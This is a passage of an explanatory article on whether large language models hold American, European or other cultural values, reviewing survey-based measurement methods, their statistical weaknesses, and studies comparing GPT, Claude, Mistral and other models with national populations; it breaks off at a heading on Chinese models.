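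The order covers only what the government buys. It could still affect models used in Europe, because a company may prefer to adjust one model for everybody rather than maintain a separate version for the government. It is unclear whether any company has done so, and hard to say whether the result would be more American. The order treats DEI as a distortion, while many Americans regard it as simple fairness. The order's position on classifying people by race is arguably closer to official French doctrine than to the usual practices of a Californian technology company.

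The EU has no equivalent. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks to society. The Act bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm and sets stricter rules for AI in sensitive areas such as hiring. Its opening passages refer to the values of the Union, but no article requires a chatbot to express them, to be politically neutral or to match the opinions of any European public.

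### Does pretraining or post-training matter more?

Comparisons of models before and after post-training suggest that this stage is decisive. The researcher David Rozado found that chatbots tend to lean left on political tests, while the pretrained models underneath are fairly neutral. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites this finding as evidence of post-training's influence. The direction of the change depends on the developer. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), instruction tuning made Llama more inclined to put a person's own preferences ahead of cultural norms, but made Mistral's model and the Chinese model DeepSeek more inclined to follow the norms.

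A pretrained model can seem neutral simply because it is bad at answering questions, and its inconsistent answers average out near the middle. Ceron and colleagues asked each question 2,160 times, varying the wording, and found weak but mostly consistent leanings in pretrained models. They also compared Olmo's stances on eight policy issues with those in its training text, since Olmo was the only model with published data from all the stages they studied. The correlation was already 0.91 or 0.92 after pretraining and rose to 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning, which suggests that the direction of Olmo's leanings was mostly in place after pretraining. But eight issues are very few, and all the collections of training text leaned the same way, so the correlation can't show which text caused which stances.

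AceGPT was post-trained on Arabic text to fit the culture of Arabic speakers, but its answers to the Inglehart–Welzel questions did not move towards Arab values. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) attributes this to the questionnaire as much as to the data. Alternatively, the Arabic text may have come too late to displace what the model had already learned.

Post-training reliably narrows the range of answers. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, asked models to answer World Values Survey questions as particular respondents from 12 countries would. A pretrained Llama model's answers were 1.22 times as spread out as the real respondents' answers. After supervised fine-tuning, the ratio fell to 0.59 with hardly any gain in accuracy, and later training stages didn't restore the lost variety. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive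 Paradigms*, found a similar pattern in finished American and Chinese models, which were all persistently cheerful when answering some questions about emotion. They attribute this to training on human feedback, but didn't test the models before that training.

Pretraining probably supplies most of a model's initial leanings, while post-training has more effect on the ones users see. This is fairly good news for a European company that adapts an American model. Liu and colleagues removed a political leaning with a second round of supervised fine-tuning on balanced examples, though preference training on the same mixture often failed. But the company would have to know which leanings to look for, and few people would have thought to check for the preference for "Freedom" or "Love" found in reward models.

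All this is harder to apply to the products people use because the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Le Chat don't publish their full training text, their filters or the example answers they use. Outsiders also don't know how much of the material came from other models. If ChatGPT gives a more American answer than Le Chat, nobody outside the companies can tell whether the cause is the web pages in the training text, the people who rated the answers or a recently added instruction. The AI Act will make the web pages easier to identify, because it requires developers to publish summaries listing the main domains from which they collected text. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish theirs.

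## How a model's values are measured, and how far the measurements can be trusted

Much of a model's training is secret, so researchers mostly study its values by asking it questions. They take the questions from surveys of people so they can compare the model's answers with people's. The method is cheap and easy to repeat, but critics have found serious faults in it, some of which affect nearly every study of whether models hold American values.

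### The standard procedure

A researcher first picks the questions. Tao and colleagues used the ten that the Inglehart–Welzel map is based on. Wightman and colleagues took 47 from the European Social Survey. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* used 19 World Values Survey questions on whether actions such as divorce and euthanasia can be justified, and added a 36-item questionnaire about morality.

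The researcher then puts each question to the model, usually with an instruction to reply with only a number. Models pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get different answers. Wightman and colleagues sent every question to every model 20 times and kept the most common answer, while *Made-in China, Thinking in America* averaged 20 answers. Tao and colleagues used ten versions of their prompt. One began "You are an average human being", and the other nine used phrases such as "typical person" or "world citizen".

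*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) lists 25 earlier studies, seven of which seem to have drawn only one random answer to each question.

Next, the researcher converts each reply to a point on the survey's scale, which is trivial for a reply like "4" but harder for a paragraph. Wightman and colleagues let the models answer freely and wrote rules to extract the answers. They checked 127 of the wordier replies by hand and found that the rules had extracted the correct answer from 97.6% of them. Finally, the researcher compares the model's answers with either national averages or individual people's answers.

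### Three measures

The first measure is distance on the Inglehart–Welzel map. Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, set out the calculation. From each of the model's ten answers they subtract the average human answer, and they divide the result by the standard deviation of the human answers. They multiply the ten results by weights derived from the human survey and add them up, once for each axis. A fixed rescaling then puts the two totals on the map's usual scale. If the model lands at (x₁, y₁) and a country is at (x₂, y₂), the Euclidean distance between them is:

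d = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²)

For scale, Tao and colleagues found that GPT-4o was at a distance of 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. The map reduces ten answers to two numbers, so different sets of answers can land on the same point. A model could land exactly on France even if its answers were more accepting of abortion and more patriotic than those of the French, because those two differences shift its position in opposite directions on the same axis.

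Wightman and colleagues use a second measure, which compares the model with one person on one question:

score = 1 − |human answer − model answer| / number of options

One measure takes the gap between a person's answer and the model's, divides it by the number of options, and subtracts the result from 1. If a person answers 2 on a five-point scale and the model answers 4, the score is 1 − 2/5, or 0.6. Even complete disagreement, 1 against 5, scores 0.2. The scores are averaged over all the questions and then over all the people in a group. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) divides by the number of options minus one, so its lowest score is 0. It also compares the whole spread of human answers with the model's probabilities for each option. Scores from different papers therefore can't be compared directly, even when they have the same maximum of 1.

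The third measure, cosine similarity, looks at the pattern of a respondent's ratings and ignores their general level. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* first standardizes each respondent's ratings by subtracting that respondent's own average and dividing by the standard deviation of their ratings. It does the same for the model. If hᵢ and mᵢ are the standardized ratings that a person and a model give to item i, then:

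cosine similarity = Σ hᵢmᵢ / (√Σhᵢ² × √Σmᵢ²)

The cosine similarity is 1 if the two patterns match, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. With ratings standardized in this way, it equals the ordinary correlation between the two sets of answers. Standardizing adjusts for people who give high ratings to everything. Someone who rates three actions 2, 3 and 4 out of 10 and someone who rates them 6, 7 and 8 have a cosine similarity of 1. That is right if the second person just tends to give high numbers, but misleading if they find all three actions more acceptable.

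### Why a noncommittal model can look well aligned

Suppose a question has five options, numbered 1 to 5, and a fifth of the public chooses each one. A model that always picks 3 is two points away from the people who chose 1 or 5, one point away from those who chose 2 or 4, and agrees with those who chose 3. The average distance is 1.2 points, so the model's score on the second measure is 1 − 1.2/5, or 0.76. The table compares this model with two others.

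| The model's answers | Average distance from a person | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 1.2 | 0.76 |
| Always 5 | 2.0 | 0.60 |
| Each option equally often | 1.6 | 0.68 |

In the last row, a model that reproduced the public's spread of opinion perfectly would score lower, when scored answer by answer, than a model that never took a side and always picked 3. Comparing models with the national average makes this problem worse. The average here is 3, so the model that always picks 3 would match it exactly, although four-fifths of the public chose a different answer.

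When people are polarized, the middle of a five-point scale is no closer to their answers than any other point. If half the public answers 1 and half answers 5, every possible answer is on average two points away. A noncommittal model therefore looks best aligned with people who avoid the ends of the scale. If two countries had the same leanings, the one whose people express them less emphatically would seem closer to the model.

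Answering near the midpoint probably affects real results. On the questions that all ten models answered, Wightman and colleagues report average scores from 0.58 to 0.75. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large scored highest, and they are also the two models described as tending to answer near the midpoint. GPT-5.5 scored lowest, but these scores aren't enough to conclude that Claude shares Europeans' values and GPT does not.

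Wightman and colleagues checked for the problem by scoring an imaginary model that always picks the midpoint. This model did not reproduce their main findings about which social groups the real models resemble, though they think midpoint answers could explain part of the pattern for some groups. They also redrew each model's answers at random from its 20 runs. The overall scores changed noticeably, but the differences between groups of people stayed about the same. Their data can therefore show which Europeans a model resembles most, but the overall scores mean little on their own.

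*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found the same problem with different models and a different questionnaire. The models' answers for all the countries studied were close together and near the middle of almost every scale, so the paper introduced a measure that accounts for this tendency.

Cosine similarity avoids the worst of the problem. A model that gives every item the same rating has no pattern to compare, so the formula divides by zero and gives no score. But a model whose ratings hover between 5 and 6 does get a score, and standardizing makes its tiny differences count as much as another respondent's strong convictions.

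A model can also match a country's average answers without combining views the way people there do. People who want religion to play a bigger role in society, for example, are more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický measured how strongly the answers to each pair of questions went together, both across survey respondents and across repeated runs of a model. On this measure, human populations differed from one another by 0.64 to 0.95. A small Mistral model whose average answers were very close to Americans' differed from them by 1.62, and its answers were more strongly linked to one another than people's are.

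### When the form of the question changes the answer

The best-known criticism of the method is *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024). It examines the use of the Political Compass Test, an online quiz that has no neutral option and contains 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned". Ten of the 12 earlier studies that gave this quiz to language models pressed them to choose an answer. Without that pressure, none of the ten models tested in the paper chose an option every time. The highest rate was about three-quarters of the statements, and neither version of GPT-4 ever chose an option. The models' responses usually included a disclaimer that they had no personal opinions, and often gave arguments for both sides.

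Small changes of wording mattered too. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the researchers asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when they asked for its "view". Across ten wordings, it contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements, and its overall position moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart. When the researchers then asked for blog posts and opinion pieces instead of multiple-choice answers, GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model went from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on about a third of the statements. Neither model made the opposite change on any statement, which suggests that the format affected how readily they agreed.

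Even so, both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten multiple-choice wordings. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the quiz on similar grounds, citing Rozado's finding that models lean in the same direction on many questionnaires. The criticism therefore casts more doubt on a model's exact position than on its broad direction. But exact positions matter a good deal here, because France and the United States are fairly close by world standards, and a test that can separate left from right may be too coarse to detect the difference between them.

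The models in that study date from 2023 and early 2024. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found similar problems in five larger models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large. They asked the models 180 opinion questions and changed only the presentation, reversing the order of the options or asking for an option's text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift was often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between the answers of 15 countries. Some shift is expected, since the order of options also affects human respondents. But a gap of 0.1 can't safely be attributed to culture if reversing a list moves the answers just as far.

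Khan and colleagues also tested preferences indirectly, by having GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and asking the models to judge them. Making the models explain their reasoning first had a large effect on their preference between long-term and short-term outlooks (effect size 0.77) and almost none on their preferences about hierarchy (0.015). The stability of a model's answers therefore appears to depend on the topic.

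An earlier study had reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on the person's country. Khan and colleagues also found unequal values with a four-point scale that forced a choice, but when they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison among 11 countries. The forced-choice result is more relevant to a program that has to rank people, and the "no preference" result to a chatbot, which can usually decline to choose in conversation. Khan and colleagues don't regard survey tests as fundamentally invalid. They recommend that researchers publish their plans before running a test, which would make it harder to pick the format that gives the most interesting result.

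Settings that readers seldom notice can matter as much as the wording. Libovický had the small Mistral model reason before answering. When the model chose its words at random, as is usual, the mean squared difference between its answers and Americans' was 0.022, within the range he found between western countries. When it always took the most probable next word, the difference rose to 0.188, far above the 0.069 between Germany and Iran. Part of the increase is probably arithmetic, because one set of answers tends to be farther from a national average than the average of many sets. Even so, a reader's impression of how closely the model matches Americans would depend heavily on which figure a paper reported.

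Newer models can still give different answers to identical prompts. Wightman and colleagues asked each question 20 times. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer every time for 77% of the questions, GPT-5.5 for 54%, and DeepSeek V4 for 15%.

### Refusals and familiar questions

Some models don't answer every question. Claude Opus 4.7 gave no usable answer to 21% of Wightman and colleagues' requests, compared with under 1% for Mistral Large. To treat all ten models equally, the researchers dropped eight questions that at least one model never answered. One asked where respondents placed themselves between left and right, and another asked how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* left five of its 20 models out of the main World Values Survey comparison because they never answered certain questions, such as whether abortion is justifiable.

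Leaving out unanswered questions makes the comparison fairer, but it tends to remove the divisive ones. A refusal to say whether abortion can be justified may itself reflect a value, since the question is less settled in American politics than in French politics. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* got more models to answer by telling them they were Chinese or American, but these were no longer their default answers.

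A model may also have been trained on the survey used to test it. The World Values Survey's questions and results are widely available online, along with papers about how earlier models answered them. Wightman and colleagues chose the newer European Social Survey partly for this reason, but they did not test for memorization. The direction of its effect is hard to predict, because a model might repeat the published results for some country, or it might recognize a test and answer cautiously.

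The newer survey helps only partly, because many of its questions, including the 21 portraits, are much older than the latest round. The new results could also be in GPT-5.5's training text, since the model came out in April 2026.

### Whether a question means the same thing everywhere

Survey answers were hard to compare across countries long before anyone gave the surveys to AI models. Signing a petition is easy in Sweden but can require courage in a police state. Placing oneself midway between left and right means something different in France than in the United States.

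Statisticians look for measurement invariance, which comes in degrees. At the lowest level, the same questions must belong together in every country. At the next, a given difference in the underlying value must change people's answers by the same amount everywhere. A fair comparison of national averages also requires that people who hold a value equally strongly give the same answers on average, whatever their country and language.

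Wightman and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Alemán and Woods, which found that value measures from the World Values Survey fail the first two conditions outside advanced post-industrial democracies. The portraits in the European Social Survey have done better, with two studies finding that they meet the second condition. France and the United States are both rich democracies, so comparing them is relatively safe. A claim that a model's values are far from Jordan's is more doubtful. Small gaps between any two countries could come from translation or from differences in how people tend to answer surveys.

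Some survey questions make little sense for a model. The ten behind the map cover topics such as happiness, national pride and signing petitions, but a model has no nationality and has never signed a petition. It can be told to be "an average human being", but its answers may then partly reflect its picture of people in general. Libovický dropped questions about income, health and personal experience, and changed phrases such as "your life" to "human life". These changes make the questions easier for a model to answer, but they are no longer quite the same questions that people answered.

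### Dilemmas instead of questionnaires

Researchers have responded to these criticisms by averaging results over many wordings and runs, and by allowing free-text answers. Averaging reduces random noise, and Tao and colleagues saw no systematic pattern in how their ten wordings affected the results. But averaging cannot remove a bias that every version shares, such as one caused by the lack of a neutral option. Free-text answers let a model hedge or decline as it would in conversation, though they are not perfectly stable. In Röttger and colleagues' open-ended test, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 13 of the 62 statements, compared with 23 in the multiple-choice version.

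A more ambitious response is to replace the questions with situations. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) turns the ten questions behind the map into 600 short dilemmas set in families, workplaces and legal disputes. For the question about how important religion is, one dilemma describes a company that may replace religious holidays with elective ones, and the model has to support or oppose the change. The researchers randomly choose which option is labelled A and which B, so that a preference for the letter A won't distort the result.

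They don't wait for the model to write an answer. Before producing a word, a model calculates a raw score for every word it might produce next. If z₁ is the score for the letter of the more secular or self-expressive option and z₂ is the score for the other letter, the probability of the first option is:

P = e^z₁ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂)

A value of 0.9 means the model leans strongly towards that option, and 0.5 means no preference. The model can't refuse, because the researchers read the probability whether or not it would have gone on to object. Under direct questioning, the Llama model refused between 10% and 30% of the time, and 40% of the Qwen model's answers were 5 or 6 out of 10. All three models in the study scored as more secular and more self-expressive in the dilemmas than in the questionnaire.

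It is less certain whether the dilemmas measure the right values. Two people and Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed 300 of them and accepted 296 by majority vote as realistic, neutral and on topic. The researchers also asked 65 people in Vietnam to answer both the original questions and matching dilemmas. The two sets of answers had a statistically significant correlation for six of the ten values. The correlation was strongest for the importance of God, at 0.65. For trust, one of the six, it was −0.30, which suggests that people who called others trustworthy tended to choose the less trusting option. National pride and happiness were among the values with no clear correlation. Dang and colleagues attribute the happiness result to the dilemmas setting happiness against duty.

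No Americans or Europeans took part in that check. The three models were small open ones, with three or four billion parameters, and outsiders can't read the probabilities that the method needs from many commercial chatbots. Röttger and colleagues' objection also applies to forcing a choice between A and B, since the model may have no settled leaning until it has to pick. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that in a workplace or a court, the choice may depend more on company policy or the law than on anyone's values. Dilemmas are therefore useful as a second test but can't yet replace the first.

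### From survey answers to conversation

Survey results are most informative about differences that persist when the wording, the order of the options and the format change. If a model rates divorce as easily justifiable under all these variations, it will probably give a similar answer when a user asks directly whether divorce is wrong. Comparisons between models, or between one model and different groups of people, are also more reliable than a single score, if all the models got the same questions and none of them simply chose answers in the middle of the scale.

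Most conversations with a model are nothing like a value survey. People's answers to these surveys correlate with how they act, but Tao and colleagues warn against assuming the same of models, which may arrive at their answers in a very different way. Röttger and colleagues advise researchers to test the use they are worried about and to limit their conclusions to it. Researchers concerned that a model will slant a French student's essay, for example, should test it by having it help with essays.

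The questionnaire may exaggerate a model's leaning by forcing a choice that the model would normally avoid, or miss a leaning because the model politely refuses to answer. A midpoint answer is particularly poor evidence of neutrality, because a model that answers 5 out of 10 on every question about family life still has to give some advice when a user asks how to tell her parents that she is moving in with her boyfriend.

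## Which populations the models' answers resemble most

The first broad comparison, *Which Humans?* (2023), found that GPT's answers resembled those of people in rich Western countries, with the United States one of the two closest matches. Atari, Xue and colleagues put the questions from the latest World Values Survey to one of OpenAI's GPT models and collected 1,000 answers to each. They compared these with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 national samples, using 262 measures on subjects from religion and family to corruption and security.

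A clustering program, which groups respondents with similar answers, placed GPT closest to the United States and Uruguay. The next group was Canada, Northern Ireland, New Zealand, Great Britain, Australia, Andorra, Germany and the Netherlands. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest. France and the Nordic countries couldn't have come first because they took part in the European Values Study instead in that survey round.

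Psychologists call populations like the American one WEIRD, short for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. Atari and colleagues measured how closely GPT's answers matched the average answers in each country, then compared the results with a published index of cultural distance from the United States. Across 49 countries the correlation was −0.70, meaning that GPT's answers tended to match people's answers less closely in countries culturally further from the United States.

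A country's wealth seems to predict GPT's resemblance to its people at least as well as its closeness to America does, so the link with closeness is weaker evidence for American values than it sounds. The resemblance had a correlation of 0.85 with both income per person (on a logarithmic scale) and the UN's Human Development Index. Squaring the correlations shows that distance from America accounts for 49% of the variation in resemblance, while either measure of development accounts for 72%, though the sets of countries may not have been identical.

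*Whose Values Prevail?* (Qi, Papyshev and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate the effects of the five "WEIRD" characteristics. The researchers gave 47 World Values Survey questions to GPT-3.5 Instruct, an older OpenAI model, and compared its answers with those from 64 countries and territories. When they analyzed all five characteristics together, only being rich and being Western had a significant effect on how closely a society's answers matched the model's, and being rich had the larger effect (standardized coefficients of 0.47 and 0.32). When they told GPT-3.5 Instruct which country to answer for, it also represented rich East Asian societies and Russia relatively well.

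A model's answers may not be close even to those of the population they resemble most. Atari and colleagues also reduced the survey to its main underlying patterns, and GPT was an outlier from every human population on two of the first 20 patterns.

### GPT on the cultural map

Tao and colleagues compared the models with many more European countries. They used the combined World Values Survey and European Values Study to reconstruct the Inglehart–Welzel map, and placed five OpenAI models, released between 2020 and 2024, among 107 countries and territories. The table gives the distances from the published article for four of them.

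| Model | Nearest countries | Farthest country |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Sweden 0.24, Norway 0.58, Denmark 0.74 | Jordan 5.14 |
| GPT-4 | Australia 0.86, Iceland 0.97, New Zealand 0.98 | Jordan 4.19 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Netherlands 0.21, Switzerland 0.28, Iceland 0.31 | Jordan 4.34 |
| GPT-4o | Finland 0.20, Andorra 0.21, Netherlands 0.45 | Jordan 4.10 |

Neither the United States nor France is among the nearest countries in any row of the table. The article gives their exact distances only in a supplementary dataset, but the table lists the Netherlands as GPT-4o's third-nearest country, at a distance of 0.45. The United States and France must therefore be at least that far away, more than twice as far as Finland. France is probably closer to GPT-4o than the United States is, since the two countries score about the same on the self-expression axis and France is closer to Finland on the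 secular axis.

All the models leaned towards self-expression, but they varied in how secular they were, with no trend over time. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o were more secular, while GPT-3 and GPT-4 were close to the world average. Americans also roughly combine strong self-expression with middling secularism, so GPT-3 may have been closer to the United States than its successors were. The article also calls GPT-4-turbo more traditional, which is hard to reconcile with its position right beside the Netherlands.

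The rankings are unstable. *Auditing and Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, used a single wording of the prompt and found GPT-4 nearest to Andorra and Finland, both at a distance of 0.36, followed by Germany. The published version averages ten wordings and finds GPT-4 nearest to Australia. OpenAI may also have changed the model between the two versions. In both, the nearest countries are rich and Western.

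The human positions are also dated, because Tao and colleagues averaged each country's results over surveys from 2005 to 2022. If a country's values changed quickly, its average partly reflects its older values. The United States became much less religious over those years, so a model that matched Americans in 2024 would look too secular compared with the American average.

A literal reading of the instruction to be "an average human being" should have placed GPT-4o somewhere near the middle of the map, but its average distance from the 107 countries was 2.42. One explanation is that it represents the average human as a northern European. Atari and colleagues found something similar when they asked GPT how an average person might complete sentences beginning "I am". It mostly listed personal characteristics, as people in WEIRD countries tend to, rather than family relationships and social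 roles.

Newer work puts the models in a different part of Europe. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), models answering as a "typical person" fell in the map's Catholic European zone, which includes France. The United States is in the English-speaking zone.

### Telling GPT-4o to be Finnish

Tao and colleagues then added a sentence telling each model that it was an average human being born and living in a particular country, and repeated the test for all 107 countries. GPT-4o's average distance from the country it was meant to represent fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and the match improved for 71% of countries. The distance for Jordan fell much further, from 4.10 to 0.36.

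GPT-4o's default answers matched those of Finns almost perfectly, but when it was told to answer as a Finn, the distance grew from 0.20 to 2.43. The distance also grew for Andorra (0.21 to 2.26), Switzerland (0.45 to 2.48) and Luxembourg (0.59 to 2.72). The default answers already matched all four countries well, yet they were among the five where the match worsened most, along with Taiwan.

The default answers were 0.20 from Finland and the "Finnish" ones were 2.43 from it, so the two sets of answers must be at least 2.23 apart, nearly as far as the default answers were from the average country. The model may have exaggerated what it associates with Finns, though the published distances don't show in which direction its answers moved.

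GPT-4o's default answers matched Finnish averages, but the model could not reproduce those averages when asked, so the match is poor evidence that it had learned anything specifically Finnish. A match with Americans calls for the same caution, because a model can give answers that are common in a country without having learned them from that country.

### Ten models and 50,116 Europeans

Wightman and colleagues compared ten newer GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral models with 50,116 individual respondents to the European Social Survey in 30 countries. Two of the ten were the same Mistral model with different amounts of reasoning. They gave the models no persona, so the answers are closer to the models' defaults than answers given as an "average human being".

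The ranking averages, across the ten models, how far each group scored above or below each model's average. Swedes scored highest and Bulgarians lowest, with a gap of 0.0896. On a five-point question, the models' answers were typically about 0.45 of a point closer to a Swede's than to a Bulgarian's. Scandinavian and central European countries generally scored high, and some Balkan and Baltic countries scored low.

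No social characteristic produced a gap as wide as the one between Sweden and Bulgaria, but several mattered:

- **Religion.** Protestants scored 0.051 higher than Muslims, who had the lowest score of any social group. Non-religious people scored higher than religious ones, and Protestants higher than Catholics.
- **Money.** The gap between people at the two ends of a question about how well they managed on their household income was 0.0385. People who had grown up with financial difficulties also scored lower.
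- **Education.** Scores rose with education, and there was a noticeable jump between a master's degree and a doctorate.

This looks like the profile of a well-off, secular professional, though not in every respect. People on farms or in the countryside scored slightly higher than people in big cities. The people who spent the least time online scored above average, as did those who spent the most. Neither result is what we would expect if the models' answers simply reflected the views of the urban people who write most of the internet.

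The questions probably explain part of the pattern. Some asked about same-sex couples and gender equality, and most of the models either gave answers supporting equal rights or refused to answer. A religious conservative will score low on similarity to such a model even if their answers match on honesty, friendship and climate change. Wightman and colleagues suggest this could also help explain why women scored slightly higher than men.

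Sweden does not seem to come first just because it has many educated, secular people. When the researchers reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same mix of education, income, religion and 12 other characteristics, the national differences hardly changed. For GPT-5.5, the standard deviation between countries fell from 0.0249 to 0.0241. The reweighting couldn't fully even out religious denominations and didn't include political ideology, so some hidden differences may remain.

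Country alone accounted for 7% (Mistral Large) to 28% (Claude Opus 4.6) of the variation in individual scores, while country and all 15 characteristics together accounted for 28% to 43%. Most of the variation is therefore between people from the same country with similar characteristics. For most models, country accounted for less of the variation on the portraits of abstract personal values, which suggests that nationality matters more for opinions on public issues than for whether someone values adventure or modesty.

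The study had no American respondents, so it can't show whether the models are closer to Swedes than to Americans. It also used only English prompts and one wording of each question, and some models' tendency to choose midpoints may account for part of the differences between groups.

### A questionnaire about work

*The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) reports the most American result. Luther and Brown used a questionnaire by the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede. Its 24 questions are largely about working life, such as how important job security is and how often employees are afraid to contradict their boss. Formulas turn the average answers into six scores, including individualism, acceptance of hierarchy and discomfort with uncertainty. The distance between a model and a country is the sum of the differences on all six scores, so it can't be compared with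 distances on the cultural map.

The researchers had eight models answer each question 50 times, first as "an average person" and then as an average person from each of six countries: China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States. By default, five of the eight models' answers were closest to the United States. The table shows the models' distances from Americans and the French, with and without the instruction to answer as someone from France. For scale, Hofstede's own scores for the two countries are about 165 points apart.

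| Model | Default: to US | Default: to France | Told to be French: to US | Told to be French: to France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52 | 153 | 60 | 209 |
| GPT-5 | 87 | 205 | 75 | 159 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98 | 173 | 143 | 199 |
| GPT-4.1 | 108 | 155 | 135 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 114 | 219 | 105 | 178 |
| Llama 3.1 | 181 | 82 | 163 | 189 |
| Mistral Large | 192 | 224 | 132 | 212 |
| GPT-4 | 195 | 100 | 96 | 129 |

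By default, six of the eight models gave answers closer to those of Americans than to those of the French. When the models were told to be French, all eight were closer to the Americans, by an average of 72 points, and five moved away from the French, much as GPT-4o moved away from Finland. Of all these studies, this one supports Mensch most directly, because it compares Americans with the French and the models' answers were closer to the Americans'.

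The choice of countries weakens this finding. France was the only European country on the list, so the test could not show whether a model's answers were closer to Irish or Danish attitudes to work. Hofstede also published scores for Ireland, and the same distance formula puts both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 closer to Ireland than to the United States. GPT-5 is about 59 points from Ireland and 87 from the United States, while Claude Opus 4 is about 63 from Ireland and 114 from the United States. Luther and Brown recommend repeating the test with all of Hofstede's countries.

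The method also has two technical problems. First, each formula includes a constant that moves every model up or down the scale by the same amount, and the researchers set these constants to centre the scores at 50. Other constants would have changed the distances and possibly the nearest country. Second, average answers to ten of the 24 questions hardly differed between models or assigned countries, so one or two questions often decided a model's score. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 also matched Iran by default, which suggests that the method measures something other than national culture.

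### Average Americans, northern Europeans or educated liberals

The studies disagree partly because they compared the models with different countries. Neither of the two that found the models closest to the United States included a Nordic country. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* compared models only with Americans and Chinese people. Its finding that the models were closer to Americans is much weaker than a finding that their answers are distinctly American, since a model with thoroughly Finnish answers would probably have counted as American too.

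The resemblance also depends on the subject. On religion, abortion and homosexuality, which carry a lot of weight on the cultural map, OpenAI's models have mostly landed among northern Europeans. On hierarchy and uncertainty at work, most of the models in Luther and Brown's test were closer to Americans than to the French. Both findings could be right, since a chatbot might resemble northern Europeans on religion and Americans on work. Mensch's claim would then hold for office life but not for religion.

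Atari and colleagues provide some evidence for the American reading that a missing Nordic country can't explain. Their data included Germany and the Netherlands, and GPT was still closer to the United States on the full set of 262 measures. But it was just as close to Uruguay, so a close match doesn't by itself show that a model is spreading a country's values. In their test of thinking styles, which isn't strictly about values, GPT again most resembled people in northern Europe. Given "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", people can pair the two things of the same kind (hair and beard) or the two that people use together (hair and shampoo). Over 20 such sets, GPT's choices were most like those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

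The map and the Swedish result both fit well with the idea that the models' answers resemble those of northern Europeans, but there is no obvious reason why they would. Finnish and Swedish text is a tiny part of what models learn from. Wealth is a more likely link between the matching countries. When researchers questioned models in 11 languages, the closest matches were the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan, all wealthy countries.

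Perhaps the models answer like educated liberals, who make up a larger share of the population in Finland than in America. Suppose liberals in two countries rate the acceptability of abortion at 9 out of 10 and conservatives rate it at 3. In one country 80% of people are liberals, so the national average is 7.8. In the other it's 50%, so the average is 6. A model that answers 9 agrees with the liberals in both countries, but it is 1.2 points from the first country's average and 3 points from the second's. Comparing national averages would therefore make a model that answers like a liberal from either country look Finnish.

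The education, income and religion results in Wightman and colleagues' study support this reading, but their reweighting counts against the simplest version of it. After they evened out education, income and, less completely, religion, the models still matched Swedes better than Bulgarians. Class therefore explains part of the pattern within Europe, but a difference between countries remains. That difference could come from political ideology, which the study didn't adjust for, or from a national climate of opinion that affects graduates and farm workers alike.

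On the evidence so far, "rich, secular and socially liberal" describes the models' survey answers better than "American" does. Many Americans fit that description, but the average American was noticeably more religious than the average western European when the surveys were done, and most of the OpenAI models' answers to the map's questions don't closely match the average American's.

To settle the matter, researchers would need to compare the same models with individual Americans and Europeans, grouped by education, religion and politics. The joint World Values Survey and European Values Study data would allow this. Each reading predicts a different result:

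- If the models resemble **average Americans**, their answers should be closer to those of a typical American than to those of a secular graduate in Lyon or Helsinki.
- If they resemble **educated liberals**, they should be about equally close to secular, left-leaning graduates in Boston, Lyon and Helsinki, and farther from everyone else.
- If they resemble **northern Europeans**, they should be closer to Finns than to Americans with the same education, religion and politics.

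The choice of questions would matter as much as the choice of people. Secular liberals in Boston and Lyon mostly agree about homosexuality and abortion, so a model's answers on those topics can't show which group it resembles more. Pew's 2011 question about the role of the state could help separate them, because American liberals were less supportive of a welfare guarantee than even the French right. A model with specifically American liberal values should show no clear preference on that question, while one with French values should choose the guarantee. The models that Ceron and colleagues tested generally favoured a larger welfare state, which is weak evidence against their having specifically American liberal values.

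## Whether a model's country of origin changes its values

Mensch's remedy for American influence, a European model, depends on a developer's country having some effect on the values its models express. Most of the evidence on this comes from Chinese models. Chinese companies make many capable models, their government has ordered them to promote socialist values, and Chinese and American survey answers are much farther apart than French and American ones. If national origin affects a model's values, the effect should be easiest to find there.

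### Ten Chinese models and ten American ones

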